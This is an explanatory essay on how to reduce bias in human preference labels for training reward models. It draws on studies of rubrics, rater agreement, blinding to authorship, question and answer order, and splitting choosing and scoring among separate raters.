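*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments on whether raters can learn to judge by a stated rule. The raters compared routes through simple grid-based games, not AI answers. In the main game, a delivery vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. All the raters learned these values, so they had the same criteria and weights.

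The researchers varied the rule for comparing two short stretches of a route. "Partial return" adds up the points the vehicle earns within each stretch, while "regret" measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A stretch where the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination can therefore win under partial return but lose under regret.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each stretch on the screen, 43 saw the regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but the people who saw one made choices that fit it more closely.

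Real raters don't have these numbers, so a second experiment trained people to work them out themselves. Ten people in each group judged 50 pairs each. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did (p < 0.01 in each case). However, the test compared individual judgments, and 500 judgments from ten people carry less information than one each from 500 people.

The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and had them judge routes in a spaceship game with different scoring. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game tired people out, and the regret group did report more difficulty staying focused and following the rule. This suggests that a short priority order may carry over better than a complicated system of weights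 when raters move between subjects.

Getting raters to follow a rule also didn't guarantee a better result. The researchers used the labels to learn a reward function, which serves as a reward model, and tested how well a computer player did by following it. The player reached near-perfect scores more often with raters trained in regret than with untrained raters, but it did comparatively badly with raters trained in partial return. This may be partly because partial return gives a vehicle no credit for ending up close to its destination.

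A third approach changed only the wording of the question, and it had significant effects for some rules and settings but not others.

These experiments randomly assigned which rule people learned, but not when they settled on their criteria. Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria separately before and after participants read AI answers, but everyone completed both stages in the same order. To test precommitment directly, researchers would have to randomly assign AI preference raters to set their criteria before or after reading the answers. None of these studies did this, so the case that precommitment would improve preference labels still rests on research on hiring, anagrams and child care.

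### How closely raters with one rubric agree

Studies of rater agreement show how much room for interpretation a shared rubric leaves. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports agreement among two to four people who graded students' answers to economics tasks using the same criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.68 on a yes-or-no formal check, but only 0.30 on coherence and 0.17 on a yes-or-no judgment of the argumentation. Agreement was only 0.31 on the number of arguments, even though that sounds like simple counting.

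Agreement on the total score was much higher, at 0.65. A developer who checked only the totals would overestimate how much disagreement the rubric had resolved.

*Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with language models and rubrics, includes a similar check on 50 items from a synthetic test set. It compares the original labels with a second round of annotations based only on the written definitions and scales. The table uses the same kind of scale.

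| Criterion | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | 0.777 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.622 |
| Specificity | 0.565 |
| Response length | 0.506 |

The disagreements about length were mostly over where "too brief" ends and "just right" begins. Those about factual accuracy were typically over whether an omission counts as a factual gap. A rater with a favourite could exploit this ambiguity by counting an omission as an error only in the answer they like less. The agreement figures can't show whether anyone did. The original labels also came from whoever wrote the items, so the figures don't measure agreement between two independent raters.

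People can disagree far more when they use separate rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators graded the same AI answers to business cases in each of ten assignments. Only 46.7% of the pairs of annotators' scores were within ten percentage points of each other. On one case, scores from different rubrics ranged from 0% to 100%. If each rater writes their own rubric, precommitment could keep all of them to their criteria, but their scores could still differ widely.

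The same annotators later reviewed computer-generated rubrics and rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. Evidently, people who score answers very differently can still approve of the same rubric, so a rater who agrees with a rubric at the start of a job won't necessarily use it to score answers.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Developers often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality, and a rubric can raise it. But raters can agree and all be wrong. Suppose they compare a plain, correct answer with a fluent one that contains an error. If each rater independently picks the correct answer with probability q, two raters will agree with probability

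q² + (1 - q)²

Suppose q is 70% without a rubric, so two raters agree 58% of the time. If the developer introduces a rubric that puts accuracy first and q rises to 90%, agreement rises to 82%. If the rubric puts fluency first instead and q falls to 10%, agreement also rises to 82%. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether a rubric fixed the labels or ruined them.

*RubricBench* (2026) reports that a poor rubric can mislead experienced annotators. Two annotators judged 100 pairs of answers, using rubrics written by people in one condition and rubrics generated by the language model Gemini in the other. Their accuracy fell to 61.0% with the generated rubrics, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% with the human rubrics to 54.0% with the generated ones.

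Both kinds of rubric were fixed before the annotators used them, so their content made the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether a rubric is better than none, because every condition used one. It also had only two annotators, so it gives little idea of how other people would cope with a bad rubric.

To find out whether a rubric improves the labels, a developer must compare them with something outside the rubric. For accuracy, this could be a sample of answers that a specialist has fact-checked. For qualities such as humour or tone, there may be no answer key, and the developer may have to rely on what users say after using the answers for a while.

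### Rubrics built from earlier choices

A rubric written before a rater sees the answers can still contain rationalizations. Developers can derive the criteria by comparing the answers that earlier raters chose with those they rejected, instead of writing the criteria from the prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built its rubric of 12 features from labelled comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite 2024 research that recovers the rules that best explain the labels in preference datasets.

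Suppose that 65% of raters choose the fluent answer with the error, some of them because they talked themselves into excusing it. A developer uses a language model to identify what the winning answers have in common, gets "explains the steps smoothly", and adds this to the rubric. A new group of raters applies the rubric faithfully. Even more of them choose the fluent answer, agreement rises, and the developer takes this as confirmation that the criterion is good. The new raters haven't changed their criteria to fit their preferences, but the criterion they were given is based partly on the earlier raters' excuses.

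*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its rubric on new people. This can rule out a rubric that only describes the quirks of a few raters, but not one that reflects a weakness most people share, because the new people would share it too.

Developers could avoid the problem by writing the rubric from the prompt alone, but they would miss what they could learn from reading answers. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote no criteria about ease of understanding until they had answers to read. It is safer to read sample answers without collecting preferences between them, and to keep those answers out of the training data. The people writing the rubric may still develop favourites as they read, but their criteria will be applied to answers they haven't seen.

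### Numbered versions and regrading

Developers can commit to a rubric in advance and still improve it by changing it only between numbered versions. Raters apply version 1 to every pair of answers, and each label includes the version number. If a rater notices that only one answer warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, they still judge that pair by version 1 but propose safety as a new criterion. If the developers accept the proposal, they add safety to version 2, and raters review the earlier pairs it affects.

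The rounds in EvalGen, the tool that Shankar and colleagues tested, worked a little like this. The InstructGPT researchers changed their instructions during the project, so version numbers would have let anyone using the data separate labels made under different instructions.

Developers should select the pairs to regrade by their prompts. For example, they could include every question about chemicals, medicines or electrical repairs, whichever answer won the first time. If raters return only to the pairs where they expect safety to support the original choice, they will bring back the bias that the system was supposed to prevent. If 600 prompts in a set of 10,000 qualify, regrading them would cost between $600 and $6,000 at one to ten dollars per comparison, roughly the per-comparison range Lambert gives.

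Changing the weights could affect every prompt, but developers don't have to regrade everything if raters have already scored each criterion. They need to recheck only the pairs whose winner changes at a weight between the old and new ones. In the mould example, A wins only if the weight on accuracy is below 0.6, so lowering that weight from 0.7 to 0.65 leaves B ahead. This shortcut relies on the existing scores being sound, so it would preserve any halo effect in them.

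The system also gives more power to whoever approves changes to the rubric, and that person can rationalize too. A developer whose model writes long, heavily formatted answers might sincerely come to believe that formatting deserves more weight. But with a dated list of versions, an auditor can see if nearly every revision over a year has helped longer answers, and ask why. That is impossible when each rater makes the same adjustment privately, one pair at a time.

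## Blinding raters and changing the order of questions

Fixing the rubric in advance stops raters from picking criteria to suit an answer, but they can still prefer that answer for a bad reason. Blinding addresses this by hiding information that shouldn't affect the judgment. For example, a rater who doesn't know that answer A came from a famous company's newest model can't favour A for that reason.

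Developers can hide from raters which model or person wrote an answer, how other raters scored it or which answer they chose, and which result the project's managers hope for. If one person chooses between the answers and another scores their accuracy, developers can also hide the choice from the scorer. They can't hide tone, length, political content or a style that a rater recognizes, because raters have to read the answers.

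Orchestras ran into this problem when they began holding auditions behind screens. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) recounts that one evaluator noticed the distinct sound of women's heels on the wooden stage. Some orchestras then added a carpet, and the number of women they invited to join rose suddenly. The style of an AI answer is harder to hide. A language model could rewrite both answers in the same plain prose, but raters would then be judging text that no user will see.

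### The same text under different labels

Researchers test how an author's name affects readers' judgments by showing people the same text with different labels. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and chose the version that better matched the style.

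Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. That share fell to 47.8% when the labels were correct and rose to 61.5% when the researchers swapped them so that GPT-4's work appeared to be Queneau's. Haverals and Martin put the bias at 13.7 percentage points, but this figure compares correct labels with false ones. A developer who removed correct labels would see a change of 7.5 points.

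Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that an authorship label can matter most when a comment is flawed. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. One group was told that a human had written the comments, another that an AI system had, and a third saw no label. Two more groups were told that people and AI had worked together. Sound comments got similar ratings in every group. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label.

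This resembles a rater overlooking the wrong detail in the mould answer. But the people who saw the human label, or a label crediting a human helped by AI, finished about three minutes sooner than the rest. They may have read less carefully and missed the fallacies rather than excused them.

Other experiments found no such effect. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave people one of two short stories by Anthropic's Claude and attributed it to a human author, to Claude or to nobody. Among the 254 people who passed the checks, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the Claude label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant. The label did change how long people thought the story had taken to write, which was typically 148 minutes if they were told the author was human and 6 minutes if they were told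 it was Claude. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on the ratings.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more precise null result. A chatbot raised support for a policy by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale when a label identified it as AI, and by 12.6 points without the label. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone remembered the label, but people who didn't see one may have assumed the chatbot was AI anyway.

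Labels sometimes change people's judgments, but no simple difference between the experiments explains when. Haverals and Martin's task is the most like preference labelling, since people chose between two texts with different labels. But nobody in these experiments chose between answers from two AI models, as most raters do. The HelpSteer forms already label the answers "Response 1" and "Response 2", so hiding the source would add nothing there.

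The effect of labels on AI judges also varies between experiments. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, 13 language models showed a bias of 34.3 points, two and a half times the human figure. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini preferred its own answers 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% when they carried its own name, and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. But when Nahar and colleagues gave three language models the same comments as their human participants, the models' ratings stayed largely stable whatever the label.

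### Arguments that switch sides with the label

Haverals and Martin also had the AI judges explain their choices, which makes it possible to see whether the judges' criteria changed with the labels. In a second study, 14 models judged the same pairs of texts with correct labels and with swapped ones, giving 5,846 pairs of explanations. Sometimes both explanations in a pair discussed whether a text followed a formal rule, such as a metre. In 30.1% of those pairs, the argument favoured one text under the correct labels and the other under the swapped ones.

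For example, when the Cockney version's phonetic spelling was correctly attributed to the human translator, the model judges praised its commitment to the accent. When it was attributed to an AI, one called it "nearly incomprehensible". The judges reversed their arguments about clarity much less often, in 9.0% of cases.

This is closer to scoring a criterion with bias than to changing its weight, because the judge kept the criterion but changed its verdict on which text met it. Some arguments would have switched by chance, since models don't always give the same verdict twice. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations can't show what caused the choice.

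Haverals and Martin didn't ask people for reasons, so we don't know whether human raters would switch arguments in the same way. One exercise banned the letter "e", which GPT-4's version used nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose that version when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labelled correctly. AI judges chose it more often when it was labelled as human-written (23 of 36) than when it was labelled correctly (11 of 38). The human groups are tiny, but labels may have little influence on people when anyone can see whether a text follows the rule.

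### Blind review and hoped-for results

At a computer science conference in 2017, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested whether reviewers judge a paper differently when they know who wrote it. Two reviewers of each paper saw the authors' names and two others didn't. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. Both groups read the same papers, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. Wang, Baharav and colleagues cite the study as evidence of bias from irrelevant information.

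Blinding can remove useful information along with prejudice, though. A reviewer who knows that a paper came from a respected laboratory could reasonably trust the laboratory to have run its experiments properly. For AI answers, the loss is small if raters can check the facts themselves and larger if they can't.

Blinding also can't make a poor method of judging reliable. *Best practices for interviewing applicants for medical school admissions*, a research review, describes a study in which hiding applicants' grades and test scores from interviewers reduced the influence of those scores on the interview ratings. Reliability barely changed, going from 0.496 to 0.473 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but according to the review, it is unacceptable for unstructured interviews.

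*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) bears on whether raters should know which answer the developer wants to win. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against proposals that had been on the ballot in US elections. Some learned their side before reading information about the proposal, and others only afterwards. People arguing for a proposal were more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it, by about 7% among those who learned their side afterwards and nearly 12% among those who learned it before.

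All the participants ended up with the same information, so knowing their side early must have changed how they used it, or at least how much of it they took in. A rater who learns before reading that answer B comes from the model the company wants to launch could be in a similar position, particularly if they expect to defend that answer in writing. But Little and Nunnari found no order effect in another experiment, where people learned which party's politicians supported a proposal and didn't have to argue. Knowing which model an answer comes from may therefore do less harm than having to defend the answer.

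### What raters can still see

Blinding can prevent bias from loyalty to a company, deference to other raters, and the wish to give an employer good news. Raters can still be swayed by anything in the answer itself, such as an attractive opening line, a confident tone, or a political claim they agree with, and by their general beliefs about what good answers look like.

Raters can still favour a particular model when its name is hidden if it has a recognizable style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight AI judges that ranked medical answers, including some from their own models. With the names hidden, the judges favoured their own model's answers by an average of 1.24 places in the ranking. Revealing the names reduced this by only 0.09 places. The judges probably responded to familiar formatting and ways of reasoning. People who use one chatbot every day might do the same, but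 this experiment didn't test them.

The preferences that remain after blinding are more dangerous for a reward model than those it removes. Raters' loyalties to different companies may partly cancel out, but a preference for fluent answers won't, because raters share it.

### Scoring the criteria before choosing

If developers can't hide what raters like, they might at least delay when raters act on it. Employers try to do this with structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores each answer on a defined scale, rather than asking whatever seems useful and forming a general impression. *A Comparison of Conventional and Technology-Mediated Selection Interviews* notes that interviews can predict job performance about as well as tests of mental ability, but only when they are structured.

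The psychologist Daniel Kahneman designed an early version for the Israeli army in 1956. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) reports that interviewers had been giving recruits a single overall rating, which predicted their later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

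Kahneman and colleagues turned this into a procedure for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. For example, a board considering an acquisition first lists a few questions that the decision depends on, such as how much money the merger would save. People then rate the evidence on each question without letting one rating influence another. The board discusses the acquisition as a whole only once every rating is on display. In an interview in the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition".

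Under the protocol, people rating the evidence on a question ignore how important the question is. This separates scores from weights, so a rater judging the mould answers would decide how accurate A is before thinking about how much accuracy matters. But the protocol doesn't fix the weights. Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit ones because executives dislike them and because explicit weights leave no room for criteria to interact. A board member with a favourite could therefore score everything honestly and then decide that the favourite's strengths matter most. The protocol mainly protects against the halo effect, and needs a fixed rubric to protect against reweighting too.

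The evidence that delaying an overall judgment helps by itself is weaker than the success of structured interviews suggests. The 1956 reform changed what interviewers asked about as well as when they formed an overall view, and modern structured interviews also add standard questions, scales and training. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol and liked it, but say that the quantitative effects will take years to assess.

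Tests of separate ratings moderately support using them. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people rated colleges and job applicants both overall and on separate attributes, and also chose between them in pairs. Totals built from the separate ratings matched people's paired choices better than their overall ratings did. In one experiment, however, this held for a set of 10 options but not for a set of 60.

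Participants in all three studies by Arkes and colleagues still preferred to give overall ratings. The researchers considered whether this was because overall ratings make it easier to use criteria that are appealing but illegitimate. In the study that tested this idea, participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they gave separate ratings than when they gave overall ones.

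*Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* cites meta-analyses in which a fixed formula for combining scores predicted job performance better than people who combined the same kind of information intuitively. It also describes the benefit of breaking a judgment into parts as still controversial.

The HelpSteer2 form already used the recommended order, asking for the choice last. This only delays when raters record their choice, because they can form a favourite before they score anything, as Lumley's essay markers did.

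Still, the order of questions on a form can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators judged whether texts were hate speech and whether they were offensive. The annotators labelled 46.6% of the texts as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The result comes from real annotation work, but not from comparisons of AI answers, and the experiment doesn't show which order produced more accurate labels.

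### Giving reasons before choosing

A developer might hope that raters would choose more carefully if they had to state their reasons first. In a letter quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Benjamin Franklin similarly recommended listing the arguments for and against a decision in two columns over several days, then judging which side was stronger.

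In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that stating reasons can make choices worse. They compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who had first analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who hadn't. They think that looking for reasons draws people's attention to criteria that aren't the best ones, and people then base their choices on them.

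This would be a shift in criteria by a rater who had no preferred answer to justify. A rater who must explain before choosing may give whichever reason is easiest to put into words. For the renewable-energy answers from HelpSteer2, "contains more information" is easier to write than "gets the emphasis right". The rater may then choose the answer that fits the reason they wrote.

Wilson and Schooler's second study casts some doubt on the advice to score criteria first. It compared 243 students' preferences among college courses with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike. A rater who scores two answers on ten criteria could similarly give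 too little weight to a single serious error.

The two sets of results could both hold, because the experiments used different criteria. Kahneman's interviewers scored six traits chosen because they mattered for soldiers, while the students had to consider every attribute, useful or not. A short rubric from people who know the subject may help where a long or improvised one does harm. That would fit both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it.

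The jam study is also weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests, because it was small and experts' ratings are a questionable standard for which jams students should enjoy. Such ratings would be a better standard for whether an AI's answer is accurate, but a poor one for whether a joke is funny. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after giving reasons isn't necessarily harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. In arguing that the change can be harmful, they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences on their own.

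The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks have since challenged the wider claim that unconscious processes explain much of human judgment. In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of their 2023 book, Dewey says they argue that much of the evidence for this claim fails to replicate. Their argument should lower confidence in the general idea that people decide better without thinking. The jam experiment tested a narrower claim, that stating reasons can change a preference for the worse, and their argument isn't a failed replication of that experiment.

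Research on annotators supports the more basic point that questions asked beforehand can affect labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people answered questions designed to bring out their own experience before they judged potentially harmful material, and 44 went straight to the task. The first group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78) and differed from the second in which social group they thought the material targeted. Drawing on their experience may have helped them see harm that others missed, or the questions may have prompted them to think about harm.

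Asking raters for reasons after they choose keeps the request from influencing the label, because they have already recorded it. The reasons are less trustworthy, however, as Wu showed by swapping AI answers. Most developers train only on the label, so this order suits them better. Those who want reasons for an audit could collect them from a separate group of raters who explain before choosing, and then check whether that group's choices differ.

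### Which answer comes first

Raters might favour an answer for its position, as the shoppers did when they favoured the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings. In HelpSteer2, raters chose the second answer slightly more often than the first, a difference of 5.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer raters read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

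Randomizing the answers' positions helps tell these explanations apart, because good answers then appear equally often in both places. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used comparisons with randomized positions, and human raters chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. This suggests that raters have no shared preference for either position, although some might favour the first answer and others the second.

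Researchers can check whether individual raters favor an answer because of its position by showing them the same pair twice with the answers switched. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI answers in several languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons. Human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Position can explain at most the verdicts that changed, and some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

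The effect of order varies much more among AI judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. One model picked the first text 92% of the time, and another picked the second 89% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges to avoid human biases may therefore introduce a larger position bias, though showing every pair in both orders makes the bias easy to detect.

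### Early and late in a session

A rater's standards can also depend on what they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that texts seemed more objective after a run of highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect could explain some of their disagreements. The paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech, the last in a 2024 paper by Beck and colleagues.

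People may also get better with practice. Wang, Baharav and colleagues gave 200 online workers a deliberately simple task. The workers saw applicants' test scores and guessed which fifth of the whole pool each score belonged to, without knowing how the scores were distributed. Those who saw five scores were wrong by an average of 1.14 fifths, compared with 0.84 for those who saw 20. Among those who saw 20, the average error fell from 0.95 on the first page of five to 0.74 on the last.

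Before workers turned to the second page, their error on the first was about the same as that of the people who saw only five scores. Many later went back and corrected their early guesses, which reduced the error, but it stayed higher than on the last page. If raters calibrate their idea of a "clear" answer in the same way, their first scores of the day are the least reliable, and letting them revise those scores would only partly help.

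Changes of this kind mostly distort scores, since a rater who becomes equally strict about every answer still prefers the same one. The preference label may change if the rater becomes stricter about one criterion, for example after reading six answers in a row that contain dangerous mistakes.

### Randomizing an order or choosing one

Randomizing the order of answers spreads its influence on raters evenly, so no model or kind of answer benefits, but it doesn't remove that influence. Suppose raters judge 90% of pairs on their merits and take the second answer in the other 10%. If 80% would choose answer A on its merits, A gets 82% of the labels when it is always second (0.9 × 80% + 10%) and 72% when it is always first. With random positions it gets 77%. That is still slightly closer to 50% than it should be, but the developer no longer rewards A for where it appeared.

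No position is neutral for an answer, so randomizing positions is the best developers can do short of showing every pair both ways. Question order is different because one order may produce better labels. If half of Beck and colleagues' annotators had used each form, they would have labelled about 43% of the texts as hate speech. That average would be more accurate than both forms' figures only if the true share lay between them. And if raters favour fluent answers whether they score first or choose first, mixing the two orders would not reduce that bias.

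A developer should test the order of questions in a randomized trial before settling on one. Half the raters could score the criteria before choosing an answer, and half could choose before scoring, using pairs that a specialist has already checked. If scoring first leads fewer raters to pick the answer with the error, the developer can use that order for the whole project.

Each rater should get the prompts in a different random order, so that the same prompt doesn't always follow the same run of bad answers. Every rater should also start with some practice answers whose ratings are left out of the training data, because random ordering spreads early mistakes across the prompts but doesn't remove them.

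### A procedure with separate raters

Under all these measures, the same person still chooses an answer and scores it, so they can make the scores fit the choice. The surest way to prevent this is to give the two jobs to different people.

In a blinded version of the mould example, the developer keeps the original weights for accuracy and clarity, which it fixed in advance. One rater sees the question and both answers in random positions, chooses the better one, and then writes a short reason. A second rater scores only accuracy, and a third only clarity. These two see one answer at a time, mixed in with answers to other questions, and never learn which answer the first rater chose. No rater sees a model's name. Software then applies the weights, and B gets the higher total if the scores are the same as before.

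If the first rater also chose B, the developer records B as the preference label. If the first rater chose A, the developer sends the pair to a specialist, who doesn't know which answer either side favoured. The specialist may confirm that A has a detail wrong and that B should win, or may decide that A's bleach warning matters more and propose safety as a criterion for the next version of the rubric. A mismatch is therefore a reason to review the pair, not proof that the first rater rationalized.

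The accuracy rater has no choice to defend, but A's friendly tone can still influence them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers even though they gave no overall scores. Developers could also hide the tone by having a language model turn each answer into a plain list of its factual claims, but someone would then have to check the lists against the answers.

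If separate raters score each criterion, each rater sees many more answers on that criterion, which should improve calibration if Wang, Baharav and colleagues' result carries over. A biased rater then affects one score in many comparisons instead of every score in a few. In their mathematical model, this led to fewer wrong winners when only one of two qualities was open to bias, but not always when both were. They also proposed that raters who see only one quality have less information that could bias them, but left that idea for future work.

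The main drawback is that several people have to read the same answers. The table shows plausible times, in minutes, for one comparison.

| Task | One rater does everything | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question and both answers | 2 | 6 |
| Choosing and giving a reason | 1 | 1 |
| Checking and scoring accuracy | 3 | 3 |
| Scoring clarity | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

Nahar and colleagues paid their participants $9.17 an hour. The rate in *Elephant in the Room* (2024), five cents for 20 seconds' work, is about the same. At $9.17 an hour, the four extra minutes cost 61 cents per comparison, and at $30 an hour they cost $2. Sending one comparison in five to a specialist who spends six minutes on it at $60 an hour would add an average of $1.20. The whole procedure would then add between $1.81 and $3.20 to the cost of each comparison, which Lambert estimates already ranges from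 $1 to more than $10.

Real times could differ a lot. Nahar and colleagues' participants took about 49 seconds per comment, including the rest of the survey, while the annotators in *Activating the Annotator* took more than three minutes per item. A single rater who finds an answer dangerously wrong can also save time by skipping the clarity score, which separate raters working in parallel can't do.

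Few developers would pay this for every label, but a sample is enough. Using separate raters for a random tenth of the comparisons would add an average of 18 to 32 cents. The developer could then compare both groups' accuracy scores for the same answers. If people who also chose between the answers gave their favourites higher accuracy scores than the separate raters did, the developer would know how much to discount those scores and which kinds of answer make the full procedure worth paying for.
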